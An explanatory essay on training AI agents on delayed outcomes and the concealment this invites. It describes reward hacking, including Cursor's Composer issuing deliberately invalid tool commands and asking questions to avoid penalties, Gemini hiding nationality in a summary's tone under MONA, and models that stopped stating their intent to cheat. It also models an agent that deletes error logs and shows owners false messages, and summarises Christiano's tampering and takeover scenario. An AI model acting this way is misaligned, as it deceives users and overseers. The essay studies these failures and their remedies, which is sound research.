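Bansal and colleagues then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by replaying recorded quarters. They restored a business to its state on a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model run it from that point to the end of the quarter four separate times. Each continuation scored 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. The continuations all faced the same future weather, prices and customers, so luck couldn't explain the differences between them.

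A reward in dollars worked less well than the simpler reward. A crashed continuation counted as a $65,000 loss, which made every other attempt from that morning look excellent, even those that did more than $3,000 worse than the original run. Over the first four updates, the share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the simpler one. A late reward can therefore mislead training when one rare, large loss dominates the average of a small group.

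They tested the model on a business it hadn't seen, for 12 quarters before training and 12 after:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times it withdrew protection, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognised the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The model kept its commitments to customers much more consistently but hardly improved at recognising the problem. Profit rose by $1,489, with a 95% range of roughly −$730 to $3,710, so the true gain may have been zero. The drop from three bad quarters to one could also be due to chance.

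The trained model's steadiness also cost money. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, while GPT-6 Astra spent $4,190 on the same business. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending was on purchases for which it had left an affordable wholesale offer unused. It had learned to protect customers, but not to order early enough to do so cheaply.

All six businesses follow one simulator's rules, and the researchers kept only tasks in which delayed effects clearly reduced profit. The training also shortened the delay, because the model never continued for more than 30 days. Even so, the study gives some reason to doubt that an agent only needs to receive late rewards. The consequences were clear in the final accounts, but four rounds of training improved one habit and left the decisions around it largely unsolved.

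### Evidence from real users

No published study or deployed system from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a language model on ratings that real users gave after living with the results. Companies may have tried it privately. After its GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which suggests some demand for such data.

The closest public case is Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards and releases an updated version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

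Whether a programmer keeps an edit is a more practical test than whether she likes it at first sight. But most of the feedback arrives within an hour, too soon for many faults to show, and a programmer can keep faulty code for months without noticing. Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting the process to longer tasks, where users would respond less often but judge a complete result.

Composer also learned to avoid bad feedback. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model gave an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to give invalid commands deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid commands as failures. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed this by changing the reward. Discarding missing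 results was less dangerous in Han and colleagues' experiment, because the agent couldn't delay the news and got the lowest possible score if it failed to give a valid probability.

Two other projects use real behaviour without asking for a later rating. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on what users wrote in past conversations, including their complaints and corrections. It uses a fixed collection of conversations, so the trained model's own mistakes don't produce new feedback. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) optimizes a recommender system for return visits, using predictions of what people will do after the first click. Return visits are a later outcome, but people also return to things they wish they used less.

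| | Source of the reward | What the outcome reveals | Delay | Can the agent influence the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, training | A language model | Whether a purchase met the requirement | None, because the outcome is simulated | Yes, by steering the customer to one product |
| Liang and colleagues, test with people | 200 people, whose ratings weren't used in training | Whether a purchase met the requirement | Minutes | Yes, by steering the customer to one product |
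| Turtel and colleagues | Log score | Whether an event happened | Days to weeks, but already over when training began | No |
| Han and colleagues | Squared error | Whether an event happened | About a day | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Simulated profit | The state of the business | Up to 30 simulated days in training | It affects the sales records, but not how the simulator calculates profit |
| Jackson and colleagues | Users' behaviour | Whether edits stay and users complain | Usually under an hour | Yes |

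Real users may also learn less from outcomes than the simulated customers did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which people had acted on an AI system's advice. Some had adopted false beliefs that the system endorsed, then ended relationships, moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief afterwards and expressed no regret, so they would probably have given a favourable rating even then. Others had sent personal messages written by the AI, and regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

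The researchers could detect regret only when a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they probably missed much of it. Someone who realises two years later that she ended a relationship because of a delusion is unlikely to go back to the old chat and say so.

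## When late ratings reward concealment

With ratings after three months, the agent learned to build System B because owners noticed when System A crashed. The agent could also raise its rating by hiding the crashes. It could write System A so that, after a crash, the system restarts, deletes the error from its log and shows the owner a false message that her internet connection dropped for a minute. The agent can build all of this in the hour it spends on the job.

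### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose the agent can hide a failure of System A with probability h, and an owner who doesn't know about a failure repeats her 4.5. A's expected later rating is then

0.70 × 4.5 + 0.30 × (4.5h + 1 × (1 − h)) = 4.5 − 1.05(1 − h).

B's expected rating is still 3.85, so A's is higher when h exceeds about 0.38. If the agent can hide B's failures equally well, the threshold rises only to 0.44, because B rarely has a failure to hide.

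Concealment also weakens the incentive to prevent failures. If a polished system fails with probability q and hides a fraction h of its failures, its expected later rating is 4.5 − 3.5q(1 − h). Reducing q by one percentage point adds 0.035(1 − h) to that rating, while raising h by one percentage point adds 0.035q. At first, with q at 0.3 and h at 0, prevention raises the rating more than three times as much as hiding does. If q stays at 0.3, hiding raises it more once h is above 0.7.

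On a five-point scale, the agent loses nothing by trying to hide a failure, since an open failure already gets the lowest score. The developer could subtract k extra points when somebody discovers a hidden failure. For hiding to lower the agent's average score, k has to be greater than 3.5h/(1 − h), which is 3.5 points if half of the attempts to hide succeed (h = 0.5) and 31.5 points if 90% do. She could instead rate openly reported failures more leniently, but if they score above 2.6, A beats B even without concealment.

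### Penalising concealment that somebody finds later

In a 2022 comment, Paul Christiano argued that penalties for concealment could make the problem worse. He imagined a business that uses an AI system to write code and can either judge the code without running it, or run it and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, but judging it this way also rewards code that hides problems, tampers with logs or fakes user reports.

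Suppose the business discovers some of this tampering much later, perhaps by talking to users or noticing that they haven't come back. It labels those cases as bad and trains the system on them. The system might learn not to tamper with the measurements, or it might learn not to tamper in ways that people will later discover. Both lessons fit the new data, and Christiano compared the second to overfitting. A system that learns the second lesson has to predict what people will find out months from now, although the business only wanted a short coding job done well. Christiano's wild guess was that tampering has a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques.

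The same thing can happen through selection alone. Suppose every version of an agent tampers, 5% of versions never get caught, and each round of checks catches and removes 60% of the others.

| Round | Versions that never get caught, at the start | Versions caught during the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 57% |
| 2 | 12% | 53% |
| 3 | 25% | 45% |
| 4 | 45% | 33% |
| 5 | 67% | 20% |
| 6 | 84% | 10% |

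Every remaining version still tampers, but a developer who looked only at the last column would think tampering had fallen by more than four-fifths.

Any honest versions also survive the checks. If 10% of versions are honest, 5% tamper and never get caught, and 85% tamper and sometimes get caught, a third of the eventual survivors are tamperers. If honest versions were 50 times as common as undetectable tamperers, only about 2% of the eventual survivors would be tamperers. Penalties for discovered tampering can therefore work well when honesty is much easier to learn than perfect concealment. But the developer can't tell from the checks whether honesty is easier to learn, because both kinds of survivor get the same result. Real training also changes an agent's behaviour instead of only selecting among fixed versions, so the share that conceal successfully can grow.

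### Looking good in hindsight

Christiano described a similar pattern across a whole economy in a 2021 story. Early on, AI systems run a Ponzi scheme and a factory that fabricates its earnings reports, and customers find out several months later. People respond by using systems that avoid human disapproval over longer and longer periods. Eventually machines hack cameras and seize data centres so that the records show good news, and a defence system lets invaders take over a city as long as they maintain an illusion of security. Each machine looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, and by that standard they all succeed.

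In the story, the machines' aims are natural extensions of what developers trained them to do. Christiano considered this one of the story's least realistic parts, because he thought there was a good chance that real systems would end up with quite different aims.

A commenter on the 2022 argument objected that companies would notice tampering, since hiding every trace of it would be hard even for a superhuman system. The commenter also argued that the harm would fall largely on the company using the system, unlike with climate change, which is hard to address because the harm from emissions falls on people other than the polluters. Using a dishonest AI system would be more like hiring a dishonest accountant, which companies already spend money to avoid.

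Christiano agreed that tampering would almost certainly cost companies something, and that AI systems wouldn't be very good at it until training made them better. He worried about what companies would do after noticing it. If a problem is common enough to hurt profits, a little extra training can usually hide it, which is cheaper than finding out why it happened. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics.

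The objection is a reason to think a long, unnoticed cover-up is less likely, but it doesn't rebut Christiano's argument, which starts with companies noticing. The objection would be more convincing if companies usually responded by removing the opportunity to tamper.

### Do penalties remove cheating or hide it?

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The model first rewrote each invented loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Another copy of the model monitored the rewriting and penalised any discussion of nationality, including indirect hints. The researchers generated the data so that nationality indicated the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time.

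Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model quickly learned to avoid the penalties, which fell below 0.002 out of a possible 1. But its decisions became almost perfect, which should have been impossible without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", but warned that an English applicant with the same figures had very little disposable income left. Changing only the nationality on the applications caused the model to make far more mistakes, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality.

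The penalty stopped the model from mentioning nationality but not from using it. This result shows that a penalty can hide cheating, but not how often that happens, because the researchers had made nationality unusually valuable. OpenAI reported a similar effect in March 2025. When it penalised a reasoning model for writing that it intended to cheat on coding tasks, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

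Penalties have worked better when developers could observe the cheating directly. Cursor's coding model stopped issuing deliberately invalid commands once Cursor counted them as failures, although it later learned another way to avoid losing points. Farquhar and colleagues recommend more monitoring for today's systems but warn against training on a weak monitor when even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable.

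### Rewarding a forecast instead of the result

The loan model learned to hide nationality because a good decision in the second step also rewarded the way it had written the summary in the first. MONA, the method that Lindner discussed with Filan, removes that connection:

1. The developer divides the job into steps, each small enough for somebody to judge accurately.
2. The agent takes a step and may explain why it is a good idea.
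3. An overseer rates the step on its immediate result and on how much she expects it to help later.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to that rating alone.

In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where rᵢ is the reward for step i and γ determines how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ, where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast. She can take weeks over the forecast and consult experts, but she can't wait to see what the step leads to.

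Suppose the agent sets up error logging in one step and writes the code for taking orders in the next. If the whole job gets a later rating, the agent gains by turning logging off in the first step, because fewer crashes will be discovered. Under MONA, the reward for turning it off is only the overseer's rating of that step. She can discourage it by rating a system without a log lower than one with a log, even if she doesn't realize that the agent is preparing to hide a crash.

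Farquhar and colleagues call the first plan *multi-step reward hacking*, meaning that it needs at least two steps to earn its high reward. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good, so MONA doesn't prevent deception within a single step.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings.

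| | How the agent could cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decisions | Convey nationality through tone | Nearly perfect decisions that depend on nationality | About 70% right, with no dependence on nationality |
| Programming | Write tests that are too easy, then code that only passes those | Better scores on its own tests, worse on independent ones | Worse scores on its own tests, better on independent ones |
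| Boxes and a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Blocks the camera | Scores once, as intended |

In the programming test, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a short problem, then a program to solve it. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but its instructions didn't mention how much of the problem the tests covered. The program was scored mainly on the share of those tests it passed, and this score counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. Lindner gave Filan a typical example of the cheating, in which the model wrote tests where an empty list should give zero, then wrote a program that always returned zero.

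Both methods used the same ratings and differed only in that ordinary training also applied the program's score to the writing of the tests. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, and they believe this instruction subtly affected its learning.

Filan asked why the model didn't write trivial tests under MONA too, since those were also correct. Lindner thought the language model that scored the tests probably gave thorough ones slightly higher scores, despite its instructions, but the team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If he was right, MONA's success here depended partly on the overseer's slight bias against trivial tests. Many human overseers would also have a vague sense that such tests are odd, but that sense may be less reliable for work they don't understand.

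The third test took place on a small simulated grid. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every other move. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers varied how many future steps counted in training (the horizon). With accurate forecasts, an agent trained one step at a time behaved well, and agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. With inaccurate forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with very noisy forecasts there was a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

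### How outcomes can leak back in

In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the forecast with a trial run. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and rated the rewriting by the quality of the copy's decision. The cheating returned, even though training still optimized only one step at a time. The agent again used the tone of the summary to signal the applicant's nationality, and the frozen copy responded to it.

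This is a problem for a reward model trained to predict three-month ratings. If systems that delete their error logs tend to get ratings of 4.5 from owners who never hear about the crashes, the reward model will learn to predict 4.5 for systems with code that deletes the logs. On the day of delivery, the agent then earns a reward for concealment. In their blog post *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah rule out rewards that developers derive by working backwards from results.

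A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice that a loan summary contains a hidden hint, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was going to do well.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA almost always gets less measured reward than one trained on the full results, because it isn't trained to maximise the total. If the measurements are accurate, the agent also performs worse. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably have rated it poorly.

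Filan doubted that the example supported the point, because commentators seemed to see why the move made sense once AlphaGo had played it. He suggested training a Go program on the forecasts of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner expected that such training could produce a significantly superhuman player, because people can recognise good moves they would never have thought of. He had noticed the same thing with students' research proposals.

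Farquhar and colleagues provide some theoretical support for this. They prove that if the overseer's forecasts exactly match the results she would get by taking over after each step, the trained agent earns at least as much reward as she would. The theorem guarantees nothing more, and real forecasts contain errors.

How well MONA works in the shop depends on who makes the forecasts. An owner who can't read code would expect 4.5 from A and 4.0 from B, so the agent would go back to building A. A programmer who knew the chances of failure would forecast 3.45 for A and 3.85 for B, so she would prefer B. Even with a less accurate estimate for A, she would still prefer B if she were right about it and thought A had at least a 19% chance of failing.

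Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They developed it for agents whose cheating people can no longer detect.

### The dispute over short-sighted training

In 2020, before MONA, Richard Ngo argued that training on forecasts brings a large handicap and no clear gain in safety. The overseer has to understand in advance why each action will help, whereas with ordinary rewards she only has to recognise a good outcome. For example, it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft.

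Ngo also pointed out that training one step at a time doesn't have to produce an agent that thinks one step at a time. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's forecast for action a in situation s. An ordinary agent would choose the same actions if its reward for moving from s to s′ were

M(s, a) − γ × (the highest forecast available in s′).

If the forecast for the current action is 8, the best forecast for the next action is 7, and γ is 1, the reward is 8 − 7 = 1. An agent that optimizes for good forecasts may need to plan as far ahead as one that optimizes for good results.

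Ngo's argument about manipulation is the most relevant to concealment. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book. If she imagines it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence her before the agent has written it. If she can't, Ngo doubted that she could judge ambitious plans at all, because an overseer who wants a rocket, for example, has to know which bolts it will need months before anyone fits them.

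Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted the handicap and agreed that short-sighted training needn't lead to short-sighted thinking. He defended the method on the grounds that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, while a small error in someone's approval of single actions probably won't. In a boat-racing game, an agent went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, and Shah argued that no person watching would have approved of those moves. Alex Turner added that a dangerous plan would require many separate approvals to fit together.

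Ngo replied that an overseer who wants a highly capable agent will have to approve actions because of where they lead, and will then approve the same dangerous plans. Shah concluded that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge actions in any other way. He expected that an overseer could if she was more capable than the agent, perhaps because other AI systems were helping her.

Shah had also suggested letting the overseer watch a whole attempt and then rate each step separately. Ngo objected that an agent could manipulate the overseer during the attempt and earn higher ratings for every step that contributed to the manipulation. The later MONA paper forbids such ratings, and its trial-run experiment supports Ngo's objection.

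Lindner gave a more limited answer to Ngo in the interview with Filan. He accepted that a manipulative long-term plan could be optimal even under MONA but thought training was unlikely to find it. Early attempts at such a plan would usually look strange and earn slightly lower ratings than ordinary work, so training would move away from them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed and call Ngo's concern reasonable.

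### Which is easier to corrupt?

A developer choosing between later ratings and forecasts has to judge whether the agent could more easily corrupt the later evidence or the overseer's forecast. In the shop example, the wrong system scores higher under later ratings if the agent can hide more than 38% of A's failures, and under forecasts if the agent can persuade the programmer that A fails less than 19% of the time.

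The best argument for MONA is that an agent can corrupt a forecast only through the current step and its explanation, whereas an agent with three months and access to the shop's records has many ways to corrupt the evidence. However, a persuasive explanation may be enough to corrupt the forecast when the overseer knows little about the work, as happened with raters judging immediate results.

Filan pointed out that the overseers most at risk are those who foresee that a step will lead to high ratings but not how the agent will get them. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high ratings won't reward the step because of them, and one who understands that they will come from cheating will reject it. Lindner struggled to think of realistic cases. Filan suggested one in which the agent hands the job to another program that is too complicated to follow. The overseer can tell that this program will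 meet its target, but not whether it will do so honestly.

The two methods also prevent different kinds of cheating. A chatbot that lies about a television cheats in a single step, which MONA doesn't address. RLHS removed the reward for such lies by showing customers simulated outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues still consider forecasts safer than hindsight for future superhuman systems, provided other methods deal with single-step cheating. Their experiments support the claim that hindsight can fail, but they haven't compared the two approaches on the same realistic task.

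A developer can combine them by using actual results for the first few steps and a forecast for everything after that. Shah suggested something similar for agents that operate a computer, in a comment on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues. He would probably let the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seemed safe to him and should prevent simple mistakes. In the shop, the developer might count crashes in the first week, using the card payment processor's records, and ask a programmer to forecast the rest. The agent can't easily alter those records, and a week is long enough to catch the worst faults.

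### Keeping some measurements out of training

In the programming test, the agent's rewards didn't reveal its cheating. The researchers could detect it using independent tests that they hadn't used in training. A developer who relies on later ratings needs a similar check. She might choose 50 shops, send each test orders from outside and count how many arrive, without using the results as rewards. If owners' ratings rise while more test orders go missing, the agent is probably learning to hide failures or to exploit faults that owners don't see.

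Ngo and Christiano have disagreed about how long such a measurement stays useful. Ngo distinguished measurements that are easy enough to use in training from more demanding ones that developers use to decide whether to release or withdraw a system. He argued that an agent that has never trained on the second kind has had no chance to learn to game it, and that choosing between finished systems is too slow to teach it much. Christiano replied that developers will look for training methods that score well on the more demanding measurements, so the two kinds will tend to converge.

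Both effects are plausible, and their sizes depend on how often the developer uses the measurement to choose between systems. Suppose a version that hides failures has a 5% chance of passing the check by luck. If the developer tries one such version, she will probably catch it. If she tries 20 and releases whichever passes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one passes. She should therefore save some checks for the final decision and replace those she has used many times.

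She can also estimate h directly. She installs copies of System A in test shops, causes and records 100 crashes, and asks the owners afterwards what went wrong. If they don't know about 30 of the crashes, h is about 0.30, with a 95% range of 0.21 to 0.39. That range just includes the threshold of 0.38, so she would need a larger test before trusting later ratings. The ratings are the same whether the agent hid those 30 crashes or the owners missed them. The estimate will be too low if the system can recognise a test shop and behaves better there.

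The loan experiment suggests another check, which is to change a fact that shouldn't matter and see whether the agent's decisions change. This can reveal hidden reasoning even when nobody can spot it in the text, but the developer has to guess which fact to change.

If one of these checks reveals concealment, adding those cases to training as bad examples would bring back the problem Christiano described, and the check would no longer be independent of training. A safer response is to go back to a version from before the concealment appeared, remove the opportunity to conceal, and train again. For the shop, that could mean sending every error report to a server that the ordering system can add to but can't edit.

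## What the economics of hiring experts adds, and where the analogy fails

Employers had trouble with concealment long before AI developers did. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describe how the food company H.J. Heinz gave division managers a bonus only if earnings rose each year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments to customers and paying for services in advance.

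Economists treat hiring an expert as a *principal–agent problem*. The employer (the principal) can't fully observe what the expert (the agent) does or knows, and their interests differ, so the employer has to decide which results to pay for. A developer choosing what to reward faces a similar decision, and some of the economists' answers carry over better than others.

### Use any signal that says something about effort

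The basic model comes from Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979). A worker chooses how much effort, a, to make, and he dislikes effort. His effort and luck produce a result x, such as a profit. The principal, who employs him, sees x but not a, and pays him according to a rule s(x). She looks for the best rule, given that he must do at least as well as he could elsewhere and will choose whatever effort suits him best under the rule.

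If he dislikes risk and she doesn't mind it, the best rule satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a).

Here U′ is the value of one more dollar to him, f is the probability of the result x at effort a, and fₐ is how fast that probability rises with effort. λ and μ are constants, and Holmström proves that μ is positive. The rule therefore pays more for results that extra effort would have made more likely.

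His example is a repairman whose care determines how long a machine runs on average. If the principal could see how much care he took, she would pay him a flat 0.25 and have him take enough care for the machine to run for an average of 1 unit of time. When she sees only the running time, x, she does best to pay him (x/2 + 1/4)², which is about 0.06 if the machine fails at once and 1.56 if it lasts 2 units. The average running time falls to 0.5, because stronger incentives would make his pay depend more on luck, and the extra care would not be worth the added risk.

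Suppose the machine can also break because of a part he doesn't look after. If the principal can find out which part failed, she should pay him more when it was that part than when it was one of his own. Under Holmström's rule, he gets what he would have earned if one of his own parts had failed one average lifetime later.

Holmström's main result is that an extra signal y is worth using unless the existing signal x already contains everything y reveals about effort. Suppose careful and careless ordering systems are equally common, and 95% of careful ones and 70% of careless ones survive three months. The odds that a surviving system is careful are then 0.95/0.70, or 1.4 to 1. If a neighbour only repeats whether the system crashed, the odds stay the same. But suppose a programmer looks at the survivors and objects to 20% of the careful systems and 60% of the careless ones. The odds rise to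 2.7 to 1 for a survivor she accepts and fall to 0.45 to 1 for one she objects to, so her opinion should count towards the reward.

Economists call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as the result that people in the field consider most robust. The principle is a reason to record why a system crashed. If the card payment company was offline at the time, the crash is weak evidence about the agent's work.

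The principle assumes a fixed link between signal and effort, but training can break that link. For example, careful programmers may write more comments in their code, but an agent rewarded for comments will learn to write them, which it can do without taking more care.

Holmström also points out that a principal can save money by seeking the extra signal only after a bad result, or at random. Checking only after bad results is risky when the agent can hide a failure, because hiding it would avoid the inspection as well as the low rating, whereas it wouldn't prevent a random check.

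### Rewarding one task can spoil another

In his Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how he moved from narrow models of pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. The central paper is Holmström and Milgrom (1991), *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of its examples is the proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, and that a fixed wage would be better.

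In the model, the worker divides his effort between tasks, and time spent on one can make time on another more tiring. The principal can measure only the first task, and with some error. If he does some of both, the best bonus for each unit of measured work is

(B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to her. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as he does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes as he does more of the other. The denominator reflects his dislike of risk, r, and the measurement error, σ².

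Suppose a human contractor builds the shop's ordering system. Without a bonus, he willingly spends 4 hours on its screens and 4 on hidden faults. An hour on the screens is worth $30 to the owner, and an hour on hidden faults is worth $90, but she can reward only work on the screens. If C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 10 and C₁₂ is 5, he spends one hour less on hidden faults for every two extra hours he spends on the screens.

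| Bonus per hour's worth of screen work | Hours on screens | Hours on hidden faults | Value to the owner, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 4 | $480 |
| $15 | 6 | 3 | $450 |
| $30 | 8 | 2 | $420 |

The bonus makes the contractor work longer but produce less value. If he doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is 30 − 90 × 0.5 = −$15, so the owner would do better to charge him for polishing the screens. If an hour on hidden faults were worth $60, the best bonus would be zero, and if it were worth less than $60, the best bonus would be positive.

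Holmström and Milgrom use a more extreme version to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. If the job is worthless to the homeowner without some care that nobody can measure, a fixed fee is best, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily, so they can afford to pay for speed. (Holmström and Milgrom mention another plausible explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through and would make any deadline meaningless.)

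Whether this applies to an AI agent depends on C₁₂. The agent doesn't get tired, but it may have limited time or text, and some choices that make a system look better also make it less reliable. If the two tasks don't compete, C₁₂ is zero and the unmeasured task gives no reason to weaken the reward for the measured one. If better screens also make hidden faults easier to fix, C₁₂ is negative and a larger reward for screens helps both tasks. A developer can find out which case applies by raising the reward for screens in a small training run and counting the hidden faults.

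When the tasks do compete, Holmström and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another. A developer can do this cheaply by training one model on owners' ratings of the screens and having a second model, which never trains on those ratings, write the code that handles orders. Using two models matters because training a model on one task can change how it does others. For example, chatbots trained to sell televisions became worse at recognising invented information.

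### Telling the boss what she thinks

Often nobody can measure an employee's work, so the firm relies on a supervisor's opinion. *A Theory of “Yes Men”* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can corrupt the employee's reports. A firm wants an employee to put effort into finding something out. To check that he did, it compares his report with his supervisor's own view and pays him for agreeing. The employee then gains by reporting what he thinks the supervisor believes.

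The temptation to echo a supervisor can be strong. In the peer prediction example, two honest people who were each right 80% of the time agreed 68% of the time. A worker who can guess his supervisor's opinion correctly 90% of the time can raise their agreement to 90% by echoing her, but she then learns nothing about the question from his report. Greater expertise would raise their agreement much less, since an honest worker who is right 95% of the time still agrees with her only 77% of the time.

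A chatbot is often in this position, since users tend to reveal their opinions in the conversation. The obvious remedy is to hide the rater's opinion from the agent until it has answered. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that their workers stay honest. The problem arises in the model even if workers don't dislike risk.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute that conclusion in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*. They prove that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honest reports. This result helps a developer who can design the scoring rule more than one who has to use customers' star ratings.

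Prendergast and Topel argue in *Favoritism in Organizations* that monitoring supervisors' decisions can turn the supervisors into yes men, so firms respond to favouritism by making pay depend less on performance. A developer who pays raters for agreeing with a senior rater should likewise expect them to learn the senior rater's tastes. Testing raters with planted faults is safer, because the right answer doesn't depend on anybody's opinion.

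Even an adviser who shares almost all of his client's aims can recommend the option that looks better over the one that is better. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the adviser knows how good each project is and shares the client's aims, except that he ignores the value to her of doing none of them. Suppose a shop owner's paper order book is worth 3 to her. If an adviser recommended a plain system, she would expect it to be worth 2.8, and if he recommended a polished one, she would expect 4. He knows that this time the plain system is worth 3.8 and the polished one 3.2. She would keep the paper book if he recommended the plain system, so he recommends the polished one. Both would have been better off if she had trusted him about the plain one.

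### How long to hold back pay

A principal who waits before paying a worker gets more evidence of how carefully he worked. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out how long she should wait. In their model, the worker chooses once between careful and careless work, and the consequences emerge over time. He is more impatient than she is, so delaying his pay reduces its value to him faster than it reduces its cost to her. The difference between their discount rates is Δr.

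In the simplest case in the 2019 working paper, he doesn't mind risk, she can't fine him and he has no attractive offers elsewhere. She then does best to pay only for the most favourable evidence possible on a chosen date. If careful systems always fail less often than careless ones, that evidence is a system that hasn't failed at all. Its strength at time t is

I(t) = 1 − (chance of no failure if careless)/(chance of no failure if careful).

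If System A stands for careless work and System B for careful work, I(t) at three months is 1 − 0.70/0.95 = 0.26. If careful work costs the worker an extra k, the bonus must be worth k/I(t) to him in expectation, so stronger evidence allows a smaller bonus. The principal should wait to pay it until the growth rate of I(t) has fallen to Δr.

Suppose k is $100, systems keep failing at the same rates, and Δr is 5% a month. A bonus paid after three months costs the principal about $440 on average. Her average cost is lowest, about $257, if she waits about 11 months. If Δr is 20% a month, she should wait only four months. A worker with better offers elsewhere needs his money sooner, so she may have to pay him on two dates, early mainly to keep him and later to use better evidence.

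I(t) never falls when it is measured over the whole record, because the principal can always ignore new evidence. A single late rating can still be less informative than an earlier one, so a developer should keep the earlier ratings and combine them with the later ones.

Waiting has different drawbacks in training, however. An AI agent that has finished its job doesn't get impatient for its reward, and a high reward costs the developer no money. But the delay slows training and leaves her with results from an outdated version of the agent. She can't use the formula to work out how many months to wait, but she can still weigh how fast the evidence is improving against the drawbacks of waiting another month.

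### When the client never finds out

Waiting doesn't help a driver who can't tell whether his car needed new brakes. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer reviewed what keeps experts honest when customers can't tell what service they needed. In their model, a customer knows he has a problem but not whether it is minor or major. The expert can do too little, do too much, or charge for work he hasn't done.

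*Liability* means that the expert has to solve the problem, which rules out doing too little. If he also charges the same price for every problem, he saves money by doing no more than necessary. *Verifiability* means that the customer can confirm which repair he got, which rules out charging for work that wasn't done. The expert might still do too much, but the right prices can remove his incentive. Suppose a minor repair costs a garage $100 and a major one $300. At prices of $150 and $450, the garage earns $100 more by recommending the major repair. At $180 and $380, it earns $80 either way. Customers who understand this will prefer garages that earn the same on both repairs, so competition can produce honest advice when the customers are alike and each has to get the repair where he got the diagnosis.

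Another remedy is to separate diagnosis from treatment. A mechanic who only inspects cars gains nothing from unnecessary repairs, unless a garage pays him for referrals. Separation costs the customer more, because the garage often has to repeat part of the inspection.

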